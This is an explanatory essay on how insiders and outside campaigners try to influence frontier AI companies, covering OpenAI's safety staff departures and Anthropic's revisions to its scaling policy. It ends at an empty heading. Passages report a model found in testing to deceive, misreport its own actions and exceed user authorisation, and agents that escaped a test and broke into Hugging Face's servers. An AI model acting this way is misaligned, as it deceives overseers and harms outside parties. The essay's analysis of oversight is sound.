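# Inside and outside strategies for influencing AI development

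## The two routes of influence and what each can reach

The few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies. Many researchers, officials and campaigners want these companies to work more slowly or take more precautions, because they worry about harms ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to systems that people can no longer control. Almost none of them can pass a law or order a company to stop, so they have to influence people who can.

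People try to influence AI development from inside or outside. The *inside game* means seeking influence from a position of access, as an employee, official, adviser or trusted expert. The *outside game* means using public, legal, electoral or commercial pressure to make a demand harder to ignore. A safety researcher who argues in a meeting for another month of tests before a launch is playing the inside game. A group that sues the company, pickets its offices or spends money against its allies in Congress is playing the outside game. The companies and their backers also use both routes.

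### Where the terms come from

"Inside/outside strategy" is a term organisers use. CounterPunch's *What is the Inside/Outside Strategy?* (2016) dates the two-pronged approach to at least the early 20th century, and Waging Nonviolence's *Movements' long history of playing inside-outside game effectively* (2022) describes American left-wing groups working both against the state and within it for more than a hundred years. The Progressive Democrats of America, formed in 2004, used the phrase for its plan to work inside the Democratic Party and outside it in the peace movement. Other radicals disliked the plan, and Black Rose's *On the Outside Looking In* objects that it tied activists to the existing political structure and to candidates who mostly lost. Even organisers who recommend combining the two approaches admit that insiders and outsiders get on badly. According to Beautiful Trouble's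 *Develop an inside-outside strategy*, insiders accept compromise as a condition of access and fear that disruption will ruin their patient work, while outsiders reject both compromise and patience.

Political scientists came to similar terms by studying pressure groups in Britain. Wyn Grant, of the University of Warwick, distinguished insider from outsider groups in a 1978 working paper. In his scheme, government regards insider groups as legitimate and consults them widely, while outsider groups lack that access. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, objected that the terms conflate a group's strategy, which the group chooses, with its status, which depends on officials. Saunders (2009), in *It's Not Just Structural*, gives the example of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group. Britain's trade department treated the group well when it kept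 to insider methods, but the government's export credit agency called it a liar when it attacked a decision to fund a dam. Scholars call groups that habitually use both insider and outsider methods "thresholders". Grant, reviewing the distinction in *Pressure Politics* (2004), accepted that changes in British politics had opened it to new criticisms but thought it still had some validity.

More recent work loosens the categories further. Banaszak's *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* argues for blurring the line between a movement and the state. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2023) links a group's choice of strategy to the groups it works with and the beliefs it shares with others. For AI, it is safest to use "inside" and "outside" to describe what someone is doing at a given moment. For example, an employee who gives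 an internal document to a newspaper has insider status but is using an outside strategy.

American political science has a related term, outside lobbying. For *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policy makers to learn why and when lobbies in Washington mobilise the public. Kollman gives more weight to the need to demonstrate popular support than to the older explanation, that groups do it for their own benefit, such as to recruit members. A member of Congress can learn something about the next election from ten thousand letters that they can't learn from a lobbyist's word.

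### Who decides, and what reaches them

Whether a strategy counts as inside or outside depends on its target. An expert who briefs a senator on an AI bill is doing inside work towards the government. The same briefing is outside pressure on the company that the bill would regulate, because it raises the chance of a legal burden. Grant and Greaves (2006), in *Pressure Politics*, describe a British campaign with this structure. Eight organisations formed Tescopoly, a coalition against the supermarket chain Tesco. All five of the coalition's principal demands, including a binding code of practice and an independent watchdog, required government action.

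In AI the decisions most worth influencing are whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, how much to spend on safety, what the law requires, and what governments promise one another. Different people take them, and a lever that works on one may not touch another. (A safety framework, in the table, is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.)

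| Decision | Who takes it | Inside levers | Outside levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | Chief executive and heads of research; the board, if it steps in; investors, who pay for the computing power | Warnings and test results from safety staff; directors' votes | Protest; campaigns aimed at investors; legal limits |
| Releasing a model | Executives, usually under a safety framework | Writing the framework; testing the model before launch | Lawsuits over harm; bad press; lost customers |
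| Spending on safety | Executives who divide up staff and computing power | Researchers' requests, and the chance that they will leave | Public comparison with rival companies; laws that require tests |
| Law | Legislators; the governor or president who signs or vetoes; agencies that write detailed rules | Briefings, draft text, expert testimony, government posts | Votes, campaign money, polls, demonstrations |
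| Treaties | Heads of government and their negotiators; legislatures that ratify | Official advisers; scientists whom both sides trust | Mass movements; pressure from other governments |

The mechanism Kollman describes works directly on legislators because they face voters. Chief executives don't, so a crowd outside the office reaches them only through people whose displeasure can hurt them: staff, recruits, customers, investors, or a legislator who sees the crowd on the news. This indirect pressure can fail. Grant and Greaves recount how 35 Greenpeace activists got into Land Rover's factory at Solihull and chained themselves to the production line, which by the company's estimate cost it 70 vehicles worth £4 million. Activists then invaded seven dealerships and got much less publicity. Land Rover claimed that the campaign had no effect on its business, and some dealers claimed that the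 protests brought in customers. They had every reason to say so, but £4 million was a small sum for a company that Ford owned, and the loss did not lead Land Rover to promise to build different cars.

Treaties look hardest to influence by either route, because a company's safety staff don't take part in the negotiations and a movement in one country has no votes in another.

### What each route buys

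Access gives people information and influence over detail. Insiders learn what a company plans before anyone outside could object, and can change the threshold in a test or a clause in a bill. Their access depends on the goodwill of the company or government that grants it. Saunders argues that insider groups therefore moderate their tactics, since openly attacking policy would put the relationship at risk. Her survey of 141 environmental organisations in London is consistent with this: those with moderate methods and good relations with government tended not to cooperate with radicals, while those that varied their methods had the widest range of allies. However, only about a third of the groups she wrote to replied, and lobbying a borough council is very different from working at an AI company. The pressure to maintain good relations is presumably stronger for employees, who also risk coming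 to think as their employers do.

Greenpeace's 2004 deal with the British chemical industry illustrates what access can achieve. The European Union was proposing tighter rules on hazardous chemicals, which gave the industry a reason to talk. Both sides agreed that safer products should replace hazardous ones, but only where the alternative was economically viable and in adequate supply. Greenpeace also accepted that some hazardous chemicals would stay on the market. A street protest could not have negotiated such specific terms, but the conditions left the industry a lot of room to keep selling hazardous chemicals.

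Campaigners can apply pressure without anyone's goodwill, but the people they pressure decide how to respond. That matters less when the demand is simple. After protests over British fuel prices caused a national crisis in 2000, the government abandoned above-inflation rises in fuel duty, and by 2005 the main rates had fallen nearly 14% in real terms. The protesters never had to say which other taxes should go up. A demand that needs careful drafting is easier to weaken. Animal welfare campaigners sought a ban on hunting with hounds for decades, but the Hunting Act they eventually got let riders in full hunting dress exercise their dogs across the countryside and let packs keep hunting rabbits. A handbook from the hunting lobby advised huntsmen to call any fox killed along the way an accident. Grant and Greaves concluded that the law had not worked as the anti-hunting lobby had hoped.

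Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, raised a version of this worry about AI in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he argued that a popular movement would oversimplify the issues and muddy the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, thinks that many technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can follow a complex subject. She may well be right, but that wouldn't settle Leicht's point, because even voters who understand the risk perfectly don't draft the legislation.

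In *Lobbying, Inside and Out*, Wolton formally models a similar division of labour. A politician chooses how far a reform should go, while one interest group defends the status quo and another wants change. Both groups can lobby inside to bias the proposal's content and outside to affect its fate. In equilibrium, where no player would gain by acting differently, spending on inside lobbying accompanies compromises and indicates that the status quo group has influence. Outside lobbying accompanies comprehensive reforms and indicates that the group seeking change is powerful.

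The result is an association within a theory, so it doesn't show that reformers should stay outside. It leaves open whether a weak group could get a bigger reform just by holding more rallies. It does suggest some care in judging inside work on AI laws, since a diluted bill may reflect how strong its opponents were, and reformers working inside may have kept it from getting weaker still.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

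The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. In his 1970 book, he argued that they can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice), and that loyalty makes them slower to leave and readier to speak. An unspoken possibility of exit gives a complaint its urgency, but someone who has left can no longer use voice (Lowenstein, 2025). Exit also conveys less information. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) noted that a complaint can provide detail that a silent departure does not, and that when dissatisfied customers move between equally bad suppliers, their departures may not even reveal that anything is wrong. He expected voice to work best where the public interest is at stake. For example, customers stop buying a food product that tastes worse, but some protest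 if it endangers health. American universities also used voice as shareholders around 1970, when they generally kept their stock in companies accused of pollution or racial discrimination and tried to change company policy.

Hirschman had governments in mind as well as firms. His preface, which Powell's quotes on its page for the book, mentions the failure of "unhappy" top officials to resign over Vietnam. Safety researchers at an AI company are in much the same position. If they stay, they keep a voice inside the company, but management may ignore it. If they leave quietly, they give up that voice and tell the public nothing. If they leave and speak out, they have unusual credibility as outsiders, but their remaining colleagues lose an ally and they can no longer threaten to resign.

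### From quiet work to open campaigning

Before 2023, people worried about AI safety mostly worked from the inside, in safety research at frontier companies, in government, and at think tanks that could lobby for caution. Few politicians then took the risk seriously, so a public campaign had little to build on. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. Inside work continued to produce results, which Transformer says include President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration later rescinded the order. Over the same period, groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, held protests and campaigned publicly, and a few activists went on hunger strike. Supporters of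 the industry organised too. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI development. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By 2026 the argument had reached the midterm elections and the courts, and there was a public call for a freeze on AI.

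Whether that shift was wise depends on what each route has achieved. Judging this means asking, for each case, what people sought, what changed, and how much of the change would have happened without them. Most claims of success are hard to support on the last question, because insiders often cannot talk about what they did and outsiders are tempted to take credit for whatever followed their campaign. For example, a new round of British fuel protests largely fizzled out in September 2005, with more journalists than demonstrators at many sites. The organiser, Andrew Spence, still declared a success and doubted that the government would otherwise have frozen fuel duty that October. Grant and Greaves thought the real victory had come five years earlier.

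## Safety staff at OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

People who worry about AI but take a job at a frontier company hope to influence the company in several ways. They may have expertise that executives need, or formal power over a decision. They can threaten to quit, and if they leave, they can testify in public about what they saw. People at OpenAI tried all of these between 2020 and 2026, so its history is a good test of whether such a job is worth taking.

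### The case for taking the job

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives both sides, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours substantially updated the review in August 2024, after a run of resignations at OpenAI.

Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models, more computing power and better information than they could elsewhere. Staff who design release rules can talk to the people who must follow them. Some jobs address a specific danger, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and 80,000 Hours thinks these can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall. Defenders of lab jobs add that a company can use safety research only if it has people who understand it. If outsiders found a reliable way to control a very capable model,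 someone inside would still have to build it into the product.

A job also gives people skills and standing they can take elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

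Joining a company in the hope of being present during a crisis has less support. An employee can complain, blow the whistle or resign, but 80,000 Hours expects that in many cases this won't make a difference and warns that it could backfire. It says wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there.

### The case against

The main objection to working at a frontier AI company is that most employees, including those in sales and recruitment, speed up its progress. These companies are competing to be the first to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and the sooner one succeeds, the less time everyone has to make the technology safe. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful and advises readers to avoid such jobs unless they have great confidence in the company's leadership, though it makes an exception for many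 safety roles.

Some critics object even to safety research, pointing out that it can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely regarded as a technique for alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also made chatbots much easier to sell. These critics think most safety work at the companies enables or excuses building larger models and leaves the hard problems unsolved.

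They also doubt the value of a future whistleblower. Companies show their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a new recruit may never see it. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and evidence that alarms a specialist may not impress a legislator. Someone who waits for proof that anyone could understand may act too late.

The history of human feedback shows that a safety technique can speed up AI development, but not that most safety work does more harm than good. That conclusion also depends on the critics' premise that the companies have almost no chance of solving alignment. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% can reasonably hope to raise it slightly, and with stakes this high, even a slight increase matters a lot. 80,000 Hours also notes that if computer chips keep accumulating while research slows, later progress could come faster and give society less time to adapt.

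Applicants sometimes reply that the harm will happen anyway, because someone else would take the job. 80,000 Hours thinks this replaceability argument is fairly weak. A company that offers someone a job probably expects better work from them than from the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest it is short of talent. Common-sense morality also weighs against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

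### A worked example

A simple formula helps to show where people disagree:

net reduction in risk = (1 − r) × (B − d × c)

Here r is the chance that someone equally good would otherwise take the job. B is the risk of catastrophe that the work removes, d is the number of days by which it brings dangerous AI forward, and c is the risk that each lost day adds. Nobody has measured any of these, so the numbers below are illustrative. In this example, a safety job removes 0.010 percentage points of risk (one chance in 10,000), a sales job removes none, and each lost day adds 0.005 points.

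| Job | Chance of an equally good replacement | Speed-up | Net effect on risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 70% | 1 day | Falls by 0.0015 |
| Safety research | 90% | 1 day | Falls by 0.0005 |
| Safety research | 70% | 3 days | Rises by 0.0015 |
| Safety research | 90% | 3 days | Rises by 0.0005 |
| Sales | 70% | 1 day | Rises by 0.0015 |

A higher chance of an equally good replacement makes the effect smaller but never changes its sign. The safety job is beneficial overall if it removes more risk than the speed-up adds, and with these numbers the two are equal when the speed-up is two days.

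Taking a job whose work raises risk overall can still lower risk if the job would otherwise go to someone less interested in safety. Suppose both candidates would speed up development by three days, but one would remove 0.01 points of risk and the rival only 0.004. If the first candidate takes the job instead of the rival, risk falls by 0.006 points. This is the best version of the "better me than someone else" argument, but it fails if the company would have hired both.

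The harm from a lost day is probably the hardest input to estimate. People who expect a fast catch-up after any delay will put it near zero, while those who think alignment research outside the companies needs as much time as possible will put it much higher. OpenAI's history can't settle this disagreement, but it gives some evidence about B, the benefit, because it shows what safety staff were able to change.

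### The founding of Anthropic and the superalignment pledge

In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, a split that 80,000 Hours connects with differing views on safety. If any of them had threatened to quit to change OpenAI, the threat evidently failed. They had more influence later, as competitors. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and according to 80,000 Hours, this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own within a year. However, founding Anthropic also added another strong company to the AI race.

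In 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. The researchers had the expertise, but they depended on executives to deliver the computing power. In spring 2024, several senior members resigned, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised share. OpenAI then dissolved the team. How much computing power it received remains unclear.

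### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than any safety team. It could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it voted to fire Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where the nonprofit's mission of benefiting all of humanity would not have bound them. He soon regained control, and the board's membership changed.

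More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The directors had the legal authority to remove him, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. The employees' threat to leave was credible because they acted together and had somewhere else to work. It succeeded, and Altman returned even though the board had judged him unfit to lead. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, was among the first to sign. He later left, saying that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for powerful AI.

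The directors also explained themselves late. Helen Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, first spoke publicly about the reasons in May 2024, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). At least one signatory told Obsolete that they had changed their mind after learning more. An early explanation might have persuaded a few others, but the board would have needed to persuade hundreds. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, argued in the *Economist* that a company like OpenAI could not govern itself without regulation.

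Outsiders later strengthened the formal position of OpenAI's directors. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they secured a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026).

### Resignations and public testimony in 2024

The superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point, and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". In Hirschman's terms, he had tried voice for as long as he thought it might work, then combined exit with a public complaint. Later that month OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to review its processes. Altman was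 a member (Fortune, 2024), so the person responsible for the priorities Leike criticised would help oversee the response.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares in the company if they refused to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising OpenAI or even revealing that the agreements existed. 80,000 Hours says that a public outcry made OpenAI stop. This is an unusually clear case of public testimony leading to change, though it helped that dropping a contract term is a much smaller concession than handing over a fifth of a company's computing power.

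On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details. The agreements would explain this if the signatories were right about them, but readers still had little to check. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new committee. The letter drew attention to the problem, but OpenAI offered the signatories nothing new in its reply.

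More safety staff left over the following months. In July OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. John Schulman, who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August, and the safety lead Lilian Weng left in November, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Brundage resigned in October and OpenAI disbanded his "AGI readiness" team. He left on good terms, saying he could publish more freely elsewhere, and OpenAI offered to support his work.

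By then OpenAI had grown by nearly 1,000 employees in a year, to about 1,700, while losing most of the people Obsolete considered its most safety-conscious. Almost the whole staff had forced a change of board in 2023, but a few safety specialists leaving one at a time couldn't stop the company from hiring and releasing products.

### What safety staff won in 2025 and 2026

Those who stayed did much of their work through procedure. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve model launches. In spring 2025 the company published a second version of the framework and placed safety governance under an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. By then Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also stepped down.

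The clearest result came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The staff's expertise mattered here, since test results changed a release decision. But the staff can't take all the credit. The company was already under heavy scrutiny because a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since one that exceeds its instructions and misreports its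 work is a bad product.

80,000 Hours also claims that employees won "meaningful clarifications and commitments" by raising concerns about OpenAI's political activities. It doesn't say what those were, so the claim is hard to assess.

Three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, wanted OpenAI's models to keep writing out their reasoning in a form people can read, known as a chain of thought, because it lets staff check what a model is doing. In summer 2026 workers at several AI companies were discussing new designs in which models would write down fewer steps. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide the reasoning, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak pressed for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI allowed METR a limited inquiry and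 assigned Korbak to work with it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 1 October OpenAI fired all three. It had been looking for the source of a news story about the design of its Astra model, and suspected them of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its inquiry. Security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak told reporters that talking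 to METR was his job. Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, but a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI has published no evidence that would settle the dispute. In April 2024, it had fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. According to *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, he also claimed he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. A company has to protect its designs, and some of these employees may have broken its rules. But safety staff need to talk to directors and outside experts to have much effect, and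 firings like these make that riskier. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or speak to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, though the fear would be a natural reaction.

The three fired researchers made their concerns public. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they urged the company to let in outside monitors and keep its models' reasoning visible, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that the industry, including OpenAI, must commit to preserving that visibility. Robinson resigned the same month and wrote in the *Atlantic* that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary. He said that he should have stayed to fight for a different culture, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former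 OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

In September Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar promise. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Safety staff had argued for this kind of scrutiny, but so had many others. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal that AI companies had signed with President Trump. It announced them in the week that California sued it over safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement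 with four firms* notes.

The terms fall well short of the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but pointed out that the assessors can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, face limits on whom they may talk to, and won't check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey that included internal incidents. All three fired researchers called the deal a retreat. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

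## Anthropic and the risk that insiders and donors are captured

The safety staff who resigned from OpenAI still disagreed with its leaders when they left. Other insiders stop pressing for caution because they have come to agree with their employer, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they learned something or just absorbed the views around them. Anthropic is the hardest case to judge. Its founders left OpenAI to build a company that took safety more seriously, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns of catastrophe. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, and nine months later it listed on the stock market, which made most of its staff rich.

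### How capture works

*Cognitive capture* happens when an insider's beliefs drift towards those of the institution without any bribe or order. *Financial capture* happens when salary, equity or grants, or the hope of getting them, distort a person's judgement or speech.

Selection can look like cognitive capture even when nobody changes their mind. People who think no one should build frontier AI rarely apply to Anthropic, and employees who come to think so tend to leave. The remaining staff will therefore agree with the company more than safety researchers in general do. Employees' beliefs can also drift because they hear the case for building AI from clever friends at work and the case against it mostly from strangers online. Loyalty makes people slow to think badly of colleagues. Outside experts who rely on a company for data have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A remedy for one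 of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, an employee who sells all their shares no longer has that financial stake in the company, but their friends at work may still influence what they believe.

James Kwak, a law professor, described a similar process among financial regulators in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators were more likely to adopt the views of people they saw as part of their own group, who had higher status, or who moved in the same social circles. A regulator could favour the banks and sincerely believe that this served the public. Kwak's evidence is circumstantial, and some regulators may instead have found the economic case for light rules convincing.

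Experiments give firmer evidence that an interest can distort an honest judgement. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews several. In one, pairs of participants read the same file on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They then took the two sides and tried to negotiate a settlement, while delay cost them both money. Each also guessed privately what a judge had awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Much of the bias seems to arise as people interpret the evidence.

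Professionals are vulnerable too. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes a study in which 139 working auditors judged the accounts in five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another firm. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman asked participants to value a company. The seller's auditors gave higher values than the buyer's auditors, even in private estimates for which they were paid to be accurate, so they apparently believed their own figures.

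None of these studies tested AI researchers, and the auditors only imagined their client. Still, if an imagined client can shift a professional's judgement, it would be surprising if friends, a career and millions of dollars had no effect.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to put the required safeguards in place. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024)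 still described a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the edition of July 2026, records the revisions:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Promise kept; broader arguments about a model's abilities replace fixed tests |
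| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause; more power for its oversight trust over outside reviews |
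| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has dangerous risks under control, in which case it must do the same. The policy also introduced public safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

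Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, the American government had turned towards competition and growth. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that no one could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. The company argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments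 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led much of the work on the new version, defended it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote that he had never wanted unilateral commitments to pause, and regretted that the original policy gave such a strong impression of making them. He also thought such commitments distorted the company's view of risk, because staff would be under constant pressure to argue that a model hadn't crossed a threshold if admitting it had meant stopping for years.

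This is a good argument, and the experiments support it, because people interpret ambiguous evidence to suit their interests. However, Anthropic has made an alarming finding easier to report partly by reducing the consequences of such a finding. Decisions about whether a rival is close, or whether an argument for safety is "strong", also leave a lot of room for the same bias.

### Capture or an honest change of mind?

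Either capture or honest persuasion could have led to version 3.0, so the decision alone doesn't show which did. It helps to look at what people believed before they had an incentive to believe it. METR's original introduction to these policies suggested an escape clause for companies with reckless rivals, which supports Karnofsky's account of his own views. But he was already married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he wasn't disinterested even then. Other staff seem to have understood the promise differently. A critic commenting on his post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

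A change is also more likely to be honest if it responds to new evidence. The trouble with biological tests and the hostile politics in Washington were new, but competition was not, since Anthropic had considered it in 2023 and rejected it as an excuse. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and they have a strong case. Even when a company has good reasons to abandon a promise, people who relied on it lose something.

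Captured people should also tend to change their minds in ways that suit the company. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed choices that worried him, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, version 3.0, and a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered with choices that had lost the company money or political goodwill, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the Pentagon. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* accepts that these losses were substantial. They are evidence against the idea that Anthropic only pretends to care about safety. But nothing on Amodei's list stopped the company from training stronger models, where a conflict between its business and its mission would matter most.

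The best check would be for people with no stake in the company to study the same evidence. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. It is encouraging that METR published this disagreement even though it depends on Anthropic for access. But readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development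 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, and the first is a business reason.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. The admission was awkward to make nine days before a share sale, but it is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because American law punishes companies that hide important risks from investors.

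Some critics go further and accuse Anthropic of *safetywashing*, or presenting work as a safety measure when it mainly improves a company's reputation or products. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a stronger model. Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons requests don't fit the accusation well. They sometimes block harmless requests and annoy customers, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made them as robust without something like the old policy. He is not a neutral source, but a company seeking good publicity would probably avoid annoying its customers.

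### Equity and the stock market listing

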